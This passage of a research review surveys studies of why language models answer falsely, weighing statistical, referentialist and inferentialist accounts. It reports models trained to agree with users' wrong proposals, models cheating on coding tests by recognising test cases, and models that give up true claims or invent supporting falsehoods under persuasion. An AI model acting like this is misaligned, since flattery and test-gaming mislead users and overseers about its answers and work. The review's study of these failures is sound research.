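The program produced 5,000 mathematical problems, such as equations to solve and expressions to factor, and wrote two step-by-step solutions to each, one correct and one wrong. In one version of the text, the errors were random. A wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the wrong solution to the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, for example that a(b + c) equals ab + c.

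Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would have no preference. To detect a preference, researchers usually check whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is unfair when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct answer easily beats any one of them, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov's own measure adds up all the possible errors:

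share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

A model with no preference scores 50%.

| Parameters | Share for the correct answer, random errors | Share for the correct answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | **59.0%** | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the models modestly preferred the correct answer to random errors, with almost the same result (59.4%) on a separately generated set of problems. The preference looks much larger in the usual comparison, where the same models ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs.

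Models of every size showed no preference between the truth and the consistent false rule. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but among solutions of equal length the correct answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The low figures for small models and random errors are harder to interpret. Small models give some probability to wrong answers they have never seen. On a related set of problems, models with 3.5 million parameters put about a third of their probability on such answers even when their training text had no errors. They may therefore have a preference that the measure can't detect. When Krestnikov had the models write solutions to 500 test problems, those trained with random errors did better at every size than those trained with the false rule. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5%.

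Krestnikov also varied how common the errors were. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct answer made up a fifth of the text but received 36% of the probability. For a fact that follows no rule, such as the year of an obscure treaty, one would expect the probability to match the share of the text. The correct answer presumably did better because correct sums follow a rule that carries over from one problem to the next. A consistent false rule carries over too, and in that case frequency decided which rule the models preferred. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

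### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model that has learned the rules of algebra can predict every correct solution from them, but has to memorise random errors one at a time. A single false rule is as compact as the true one, so a model should be equally likely to learn either. The explanation also implies that a longer and more complicated false rule should give the truth a larger advantage.

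Krestnikov trained models on multiplications that were off by an amount taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share did not rise as the table grew. It was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. An earlier version of the paper relied on a different experiment, in which mixing two false rules instead of using one raised the models' score on the usual comparison from 47% to 79%. On the new measure the share stayed at 48%, so Krestnikov withdrew that argument, along with the claims that models do worse than chance against a consistent rule and that the preference for truth appears at every size. The title still mentions compression, but only as the idea that motivated the work.

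It did seem to matter whether a model could predict the error from the problem. In a further experiment, on larger models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov made each wrong answer by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. A digit in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn to look it up.

| How the text chooses its wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
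|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one visible digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| The text has no wrong answers | 96.4–99.0% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was 48% to 49%.

A share below 50% suggests that the models had come to favour the error, but they may instead have been less sure of the arithmetic and spread their probability over other wrong answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held about 65% against the particular wrong answer that the text would have used. Krestnikov kept only the ratios and deleted the models, so nobody can now check which explanation is right. The random and predictable versions of the text also used different problems.

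One result doesn't fit the pattern. The table with a single number is a consistent false rule, because it adds the same amount every time, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every size. Krestnikov notes that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has no tested explanation. An inferentialist might suggest that the false step conflicts with the correct arithmetic around it.

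Krestnikov tested the idea on ordinary prose by replacing names throughout 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals, choosing them in 46% to 49% of new pairs. Some altered sentences are true, since "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". With random replacements, the models preferred the original about 70% of the time. But a random replacement can take so many forms that even a model with no preference for truth would prefer the original in nearly every comparison, so the 70% figure is not evidence of such a preference.

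Krestnikov ran these experiments alone, on models far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and makes no claims about larger ones. Apart from the Wikipedia test, the experiments all concern mathematics, where knowing one answer helps with the next. The results fit the witness model well in that domain. Learning to predict text gives truth a slight advantage over scattered errors, and usually none over errors that follow a pattern.

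### Training a model on its own consistent claims

A developer can also have a model check its claims against one another explicitly. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They had the model generate roughly 100 "seed" claims. For each seed, the model then wrote further claims that followed from it and others that contradicted it, and estimated the probability that each claim was true. A program chose the most probable set of true and false labels that contained no contradiction, and they trained the model on the result.

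Suppose the model gives the seed claim "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" a probability of 0.6. From this claim it derives "A person on the Moon can see objects a few metres wide", which it gives 0.1. It also writes a contradicting claim, "The wall is too narrow to see from the Moon", which it gives 0.8. If the seed is true, the derived claim must be true and the contradicting claim false, and this combination scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the derived claim can be false and the contradicting claim true, which are their more probable values, and this combination scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. The program therefore labels the seed false, although the model on its own would have accepted it.

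In this form, the check can count against a seed claim but never in its favour. If the model assigns a high probability to everything that follows from the seed and a low probability to everything that contradicts it, both scores shrink by the same factor, so the result depends only on the seed's own probability. The method therefore enforces consistency but does not reward mutual support, which coherentists also consider part of coherence.

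Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims that require common sense about people and things. With ordinary prompting, the model judged 71.7% of them correctly. After training on claims that it had generated and the program had checked for consistency, without human labels, it judged 83.5% correctly. When they left out the consistency check and trained on everything the model had generated, accuracy reached only 77.5%. Training on the seed claims alone gave 80.0%, so the additional claims helped only once the program had checked them. With three runs per method and margins of three to five points, the size of these differences is uncertain.

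The model received no new information about the world, so it must already have encoded what it needed to reject many of the false claims. This counts against the referentialist's prediction that coherence training would have little effect. It doesn't distinguish the inferentialist account from the statistical one, since both predict an improvement on common-sense questions. CREAK also measures how well a model judges claims written by others, not how often it asserts falsehoods or declines to answer.

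A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", the original model called both claims true 34% of the time. The full method reduced this to 19%, and a version that generated only contradicting claims reduced it to 12%, but that version was no more accurate than the full method (72% compared with 73%). A model can also be accurate without being consistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of a set of logic questions correctly, but stayed consistent across logically related rewordings, such as double negations, on only 60.3%.

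### Why the starting claims matter

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method improves accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose that, before training, a model answers a question correctly with probability a and answers related seed questions correctly with probability at least s. The simplified method is guaranteed to help if seeing a correct seed answer raises the model's chance of answering the original question correctly to at least a/s on average.

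For example, if a = 0.4 and s = 0.8, a correct seed answer must raise the model's chance of answering correctly to at least 0.5. Correct seeds then contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the model's new accuracy, which equals its old accuracy, and any correct answers that follow wrong seeds add to that. Since a probability can't exceed 1, s must be at least as large as a, so the seed answers must be right at least as often as the model already is on the question at hand, and in practice a good deal more often. Akyürek and colleagues expect this to hold because claims that a model finds probable usually appeared often in its training text, but popular misconceptions appeared often too. The proof also leaves out the consistency check, so it explains why training on a model's own claims can work, but not what the check adds.

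Their other experiments show that the method spreads the implications of its seeds, whether or not the seeds are true. If a developer trains a model on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model usually can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is. Ordinary training produced correct answers to such reversed questions 2% of the time, and Deductive Closure Training 48%. In another test, the seeds were invented facts that contradicted what the model had learned, and the program treated them as true. After ordinary training on ten of these, the model gave the answer that followed from them 0.7% of the time. The best version of Deductive Closure Training raised this to 41.7%. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to produce consistent misinformation.

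Later researchers have studied many variants under the name consistency training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for more of it, write the general objective roughly as

L + λ × φ

Here L measures how well the model does by some outside standard (such as correct answers), φ measures how consistent its outputs are, and λ sets the balance between them. They warn against training on φ alone, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by saying very little.

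Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already had a fault. In one experiment, they trained models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirms it. The models learned to agree with wrong proposals too, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind, which trains a model to process a question the same way whether or not the user has expressed an opinion, made the models agree with wrong proposals more often, by 19 percentage points on average. Across the five methods that train a model on selected or revised versions of its own answers, only 25% of 174 runs reduced the fault.

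By contrast, consistency training usually reduced cheating on tasks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that survives changes of wording, while cheating takes many forms that don't reinforce one another. This matches the earlier distinction between a shared myth and scattered errors. But control training, in which models learned from their own answers with no consistency method, also reduced cheating, so much of that improvement seems to have come from something other than consistency. The control training did not increase agreement with wrong proposals, which suggests that the consistency methods caused that increase.

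The effect of consistency training also depends on the starting model. The training raised the tendency to agree by about 20 points in models with only pretraining, but left it almost unchanged in Llama models already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani point to earlier work in which the same kind of training reinforced good answers, because the models usually answered well when the user expressed no opinion.

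### Labels that predict one another

Deductive Closure Training checks a few closely related claims at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead looked for coherence across thousands of examples. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels "true" and "false" that best fit together according to a pretrained model. It scores a set of labels by

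U = α × P − I

where I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. To calculate P, the method hides each label in turn, asks how probable the model finds it given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. P comes close to C. I. Lewis's idea of congruence, in which each claim is more probable given the rest.

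One of their illustrations uses four claims: (1) honesty is more harmless than lying, (2) lying is more harmless than honesty, (3) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and (4) cheating on the tests is more harmless than writing correct code. Labelling 1 and 4 true and the other two false involves no contradiction. But a model given the label that honesty is more harmless will predict that correct code is too, so these labels predict one another badly. Labelling 1 and 3 true instead gives a better score. Reversing all four of those labels would also avoid contradiction, and only what the model has learned about the word "harmless" counts against doing so.

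Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with eight random labels and adds one at a time. For each new claim, it picks the label that the model assigns the highest probability, given the existing labels, then repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even when the score falls, to avoid getting stuck early.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on these labels and compared them with the same models trained on labels from an answer key or from people.

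| Task | Labels from the coherence search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Recognising correct solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |

An older method that relied on logical consistency without mutual predictability reached 63%, 67% and 53% on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues also found that mutual predictability was the more important part of their own score. Removing the check for contradictions made only a moderate difference on the first task, but on the third, the search then almost always gave every example the same label.

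The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, also used labels from the coherence search to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well on average as one trained on the company's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The first task is especially encouraging for inferentialists because a model that merely repeated popular misconceptions would label them true. The largest Llama model evidently encodes enough to identify most of them as false, regardless of how it would answer a direct question. However, its training text may have included the test questions and answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama, but they point out that it can't explain the results with Claude, for which they used Anthropic's unpublished data.

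A coherent set of labels can also track the wrong property. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, since a model could not infer this preference from the poems. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search kept revising its early choices.

### When something else is more salient than truth

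The failure on the poems was by design, and a developer would expect it. A more worrying case is a set of claims that differ in truth but also in some other way that a model picks up more easily. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, created such sets to test a range of methods that use no answer key, or only a key to much easier questions. Because the full coherence search takes a lot of compute, they instead had a model label examples repeatedly, showing it its previous labels each time. Earlier work had found that this produces labels of similar accuracy.

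In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The statement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense did so by less than 2.

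Another test used public statements that a fact-checking website had assessed, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. The two labels were unrelated. Every method sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked about it, and almost every method still did so when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exceptions combined many classifiers that read the model's internal states, but these didn't do well on every test.

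The methods were also too confident about claims that have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues tested them on a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, and wanted them to be confident about the maths but hesitant about the opinions. Every method without an answer key was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

No method was reliable on any of these challenges. The models were fairly small (8 and 70 billion parameters), and truth might be more salient in larger ones. But developers would most want such methods for questions that people can't answer, where nobody would have the correct labels needed to notice that a model had sorted claims by politics. The model's labels would fit together well whether it had sorted by politics or by truth. This is a practical version of the coherent fiction objection, except that the rival system of claims comes from the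 most obvious pattern the model finds in the data rather than from a novelist.

### Detection by disagreement

A lack of coherence can also reveal that a model is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question ten times and use a language model or similar software to group answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, a criterion for sameness of meaning that an inferentialist could accept. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.

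If p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

−Σ p(m) ln p(m)

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (Farquhar et al., 2024) describes a method of asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. This measure, called semantic entropy, is 0 when ten answers all have the same meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. An even split between the two would give an entropy of 0.69, and ten answers with different meanings would give 2.3. A chatbot could decline to answer whenever the entropy was too high.

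Farquhar and colleagues tried this with several open-weight models on trivia, science and other questions. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. Measuring variation in the exact wording instead gave 69%. The method sometimes makes mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about the launch of a television service.

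Checking whether a model's answers disagree gives the inferentialist the help needed with obscure birthdays, because disagreement is a reason to abstain. The method works only on errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't help when a model has learned a mistake from its training text and repeats it every time.

### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question many times. They took the model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more at random. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.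 So as models improve, repeated sampling can reveal a smaller share of their errors.

Semantic entropy did no better than chance on these self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on a set of science questions, it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 88% of the time when the error was inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when it was self-consistent. Chance would give 50%. Asking the model whether its answer was true and training a classifier on its internal states also worked less well on self-consistent errors, although the classifier held up best.

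Sixteen answers from one model can all repeat the same error, so a second model may provide a more independent check. On the questions where a Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used a second model's internal states, detection of the Llama 3.1 model's self-consistent errors rose from 79% to 87%.

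Newer models usually reason step by step before answering, and this seems to make their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, leaving their parameters unchanged, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and it rose in all ten comparisons across models and tests. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning models therefore make fewer errors overall, but checking whether a model's answers agree is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

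How useful agreement is depends on which errors a model tends to make. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested several ways to flag confident mistakes by a small model that runs on Apple devices, all of which need little computation, and only comparing five answers worked robustly. By contrast, Althoubi describes a study by Ding in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered difficult multiple-choice science questions many times. Where more than 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, though the exact figure is uncertain because the data came from students' separate runs. Asking a different company's model may not be enough either, since Ding also found confident errors that recurred across models from different providers, according to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026).

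## Which questions models answer falsely

Researchers can detect guessing by comparing a model's answers with one another, but they have to check the answers against the facts to find out which subjects the model gets wrong. All three accounts predict errors about rare facts, but only the inferentialist account predicts that models will reject popular misconceptions that conflict with much else they have learned.

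### Rare facts

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues searched the training text of several models for documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The more of these documents they found, the more often the models answered correctly. Alex Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern the same year, using Wikipedia page views to measure a subject's popularity. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such work, reports that improvements in models tend to favour facts that appear often in the training text.

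*NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the comparison on nanochat, a small model whose training text is public. Nanochat was more than twice as accurate when a question's answer appeared in over 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five.

Much larger models show the same pattern. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had models describe rivers, natural disasters and cars, then used software to split each description into individual claims and check them against Wikipedia. For popular subjects, such as the Yangtze, Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-5. For rare ones, such as the River Yare in England, it supported only 50% to 63%. Part of this gap may exist because Wikipedia has less information about obscure rivers, so it may not support some true claims.

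Obscure rivers also share their names with other rivers more often. Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and a model asked about the one in Argentina might describe the one in Arizona. An externalist about reference can predict this kind of error, and so should also expect somewhat more errors about rare things.

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, to test whether a model has stored the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers give it the article's text up to the club's name, then have it continue the passage or answer a question added at the end. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four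 questions without that text, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The researchers ask each question eight times, and more than half of the graded answers must be right.

By this test, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when answering without reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall.

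These facts all come from Wikipedia, so they are less rare than a birthday that appears once in the training text, and the results don't contradict the theorem about such birthdays. But the results do show that the theorem covers only some errors about rare facts, because it concerns missing information. The broader statistical assumption, that models reproduce what their training text often states, fits the failures of recall fairly well.

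An inferentialist can explain why reasoning helped, since related claims may have led the models to the answer. But someone who understands that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk should also be able to say which band first played there, and the models did worse on these reversed questions. They recognised the right answer equally well in multiple-choice versions, so they could evidently identify correct claims that they couldn't produce. Neither account explains all of this, but the referentialist account explains less, because reasoning gives a model no new contact with Oasis.

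Models don't always make more errors on rare subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 600 subjects at three levels of popularity, measured by how many statements the database Wikidata has about each. The paper reports precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of reference facts that the model states.

| | Rare subjects | Middle group | Popular subjects |
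|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek's model behaved as all three accounts predict. GPT-5.4 gave more of the facts about popular subjects than about less popular ones, but a larger share of its claims about popular subjects was wrong. None of the three accounts predicted this reversal. The statistical account is still consistent with it, because its minimum error rate applies only to models that imitate their training text, and a model may have learned to produce few claims about subjects on which it has little information. The reversal may occur because a familiar name makes a model more likely to answer even when it lacks the particular fact.

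### Familiar names and missing facts

In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished names the model had learned facts about from names it hadn't. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names made the model decline questions about famous people, while strengthening the pattern for known names made it invent details about people who don't exist. The researchers found these patterns in the version with only pretraining, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal for refusals.

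In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to answer or decline a question. Internal features that lead the model to decline are active by default, but other features, which respond to familiar names and known answers, suppress them. So the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin played chess.

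The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The Anthropic researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

This fits the statistical and inferentialist accounts equally well. On the statistical account, training text contains many facts about people with familiar names, so familiarity helps predict when an answer is likely to be marked correct. An inferentialist can say that the model has confused support for one claim with support for another, since knowing that Karpathy is an AI researcher does not entitle anyone to say what he wrote. As with Adam Kalai's birthday, the error doesn't seem to come from a failure of reference.

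If models decide whether to answer based on how familiar a name is, they should answer falsely most often when the name is well known but the requested fact is not. This could explain why GPT-5.4 was less accurate about popular subjects, although *Beyond Questions* measured only the model's output, not its internal processing.

A model can also answer when nobody could know the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others relied on a passage from which the necessary information was missing. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin a refusal:

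margin = score of best answering token − score of best declining token

A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did. The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did distinguish between the two. But the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

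To find which parts of a model produce this preference, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close them all. The components whose gates stayed in place despite this pressure made up about 5% of a typical model. Those that favoured answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the preference already built up.

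They then tested what the components do by strengthening them.

| | Unanswerable questions the models answered | Answerable questions the models declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components strengthened up to threefold | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Declining components strengthened up to threefold | 19.7% | 41.5% |

In both cases, the models made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Strengthening the answering components much further almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but strengthening the declining components never eliminated answers to unanswerable ones, even at a thousand times their normal strength.

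With the declining components removed, the models switched from declining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. Removing the answering components unexpectedly had the same effect, and also made the models worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The answering components evidently carry information about whether the model should answer, as well as pushing it to do so.

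Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to use the circuit to decide when to abstain. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preference, and declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The models therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable that they did not fully use. This is consistent with the statistical account's claim that better training could produce better abstention, but the experiment did not change the rewards, so it can't show that scoring caused the problem.

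Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless familiarity overrides this. In these ten models, a preference for answering comes first, and the components that favour declining push against it. The models and questions differ, so both descriptions may be right. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy's papers.

### Invented references

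Models have also made up papers. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write short literature reviews, then looked up every work it cited. They found that 55% did not exist.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if the fitted trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, including the finding that models invent references. Given the same prompts, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented references, though some other models still did. Another 34% of the findings had weakened, including those on difficulty with reversed questions and hallucinations in niche subjects.

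Invented references were already a problem for the statistical account, but its supporters can explain the decline in two ways. Newer models may have memorized more titles, or developers may have trained them to omit references they can't recall. Naboulsi's experiment showed that post-training can greatly change how often models invent references. Queen and Zou tested finished models and did not separate these two causes. An inferentialist could equally say that the newer models are better at detecting when a reference lacks support.

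The decline counts against the crudest version of referentialism, since the models can cite papers correctly without ever having handled one. It is compatible with a version that accepts text as a substitute for contact in the case of titles and dates.

### Popular misconceptions

Training on more text about a subject doesn't help a model answer correctly if much of that text is wrong. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. One of the questions is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a popular belief with little evidence behind it.

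People gave true answers to 94% of the questions, while the best model managed 58%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, although they did better on ordinary trivia. The test exaggerates the problem because the researchers dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 had answered correctly, and because they counted uninformative replies as truthful, which helped the smaller models.

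Even so, this is the best evidence against the inferentialist's prediction. The models were trained on a great deal of text about these subjects and still repeated the myths. The referentialist and statistical accounts both predict this, but the statistical account also explains why larger models could do worse, since a larger model predicts its training text better, including the false parts. The referentialist assumption about contact doesn't explain this.

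Newer models behave differently. Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model on coherent labels, and it identified most of the true answers on TruthfulQA, although it was judging answers rather than writing them.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) describes a strong tendency in language models to reject false claims, even when asked only what the user believes. Ten open-weight models were given a statement such as "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often said no when X was false. In about 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, they checked whether X was true, although nobody had asked them to. They answered 25% of the questions about false beliefs correctly when they made this check, and 76% when they didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised the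 share of correct answers about false beliefs from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". The false claims were not necessarily popular ones, but the models were clearly not repeating whatever the user said.

The inferentialist prediction may therefore hold for newer models, which could have learned enough to detect that many myths conflict with other facts. But developers may also have corrected the best-known myths one by one in post-training, or included articles debunking them in the training text. The statistical account predicts fewer errors in either case, so both accounts now fit the evidence about equally well. To test between them, researchers would need a widespread falsehood that nobody has corrected but that conflicts with other facts in the training text. Krestnikov came closest to this test by training small models on mathematics with a consistent false rule, and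 the models did not favor correct answers over false ones.

### True claims under pressure

A model may reject a myth because it has learned the correct answer as a fixed response, or because it has connected that answer to reasons. Researchers can investigate which by testing what makes the model give up the answer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 on five claims: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

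Every conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then argued with it without offering any evidence about the claim. Some messages appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user over its training data. Others argued that the model merely repeats patterns and can't know whether its data are right. The researchers also used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised how it argued. They counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or said it could no longer judge.

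All 16 models gave in at some point. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to persuade all of them. Some of the newer ones resisted these appeals and gave in only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed to put its training data aside and wrote, "The Earth is flat." After accepting the same claim, GPT-4o made up others to fit it, such as a sun that circles overhead like a lamp to explain day and night.

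The study shows that such failures occur, but not how often. Each test had five runs, and a single failure among them was enough to count. The researchers told the models not to play along hypothetically, but some may have done so anyway. They also did not test people in the same conversations. Queen and Zou list abandoning correct answers when challenged among the expired findings. That is compatible with this result, because a model can withstand an ordinary objection and still lose a long argument with a determined philosopher.

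An inferentialist would expect a claim with many connections to be hard to argue away. Anyone who accepts that the Earth is flat also has to give up much of what they believe about navigation, time zones and astronomy. But the models gave up these claims in response to arguments that had nothing to do with the shape of the Earth. Sokol and colleagues observe that the models abandoned a claim when they had no reply to an argument, and otherwise kept it. None of them kept the claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument, which would have been the sensible response.

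In Brandom's theory, speakers are entitled to many claims by default, and a challenge to one of them needs its own reasons. The sceptical argument gives no such reasons. If a model's training data might be wrong about everything, that is a reason to doubt all its claims equally, and it doesn't support the claim that the Earth is flat. So the models could follow the steps of an argument but were poor at keeping track of what it entitled them to conclude.

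The statistical account explains the appeals to friendship better, since people who judge answers often prefer agreement, and training can reward it. It explains less about why sceptical arguments worked on models that resisted those appeals.

Those arguments resemble the referentialist's complaint that a text-trained model has no independent contact with the world. But most people also know about the Moon landings only from what others have said and recorded, and they don't usually conclude that the landings might be fake. So lack of contact alone can't explain why the models gave in.

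## Whether retrieved documents ground a model's answers

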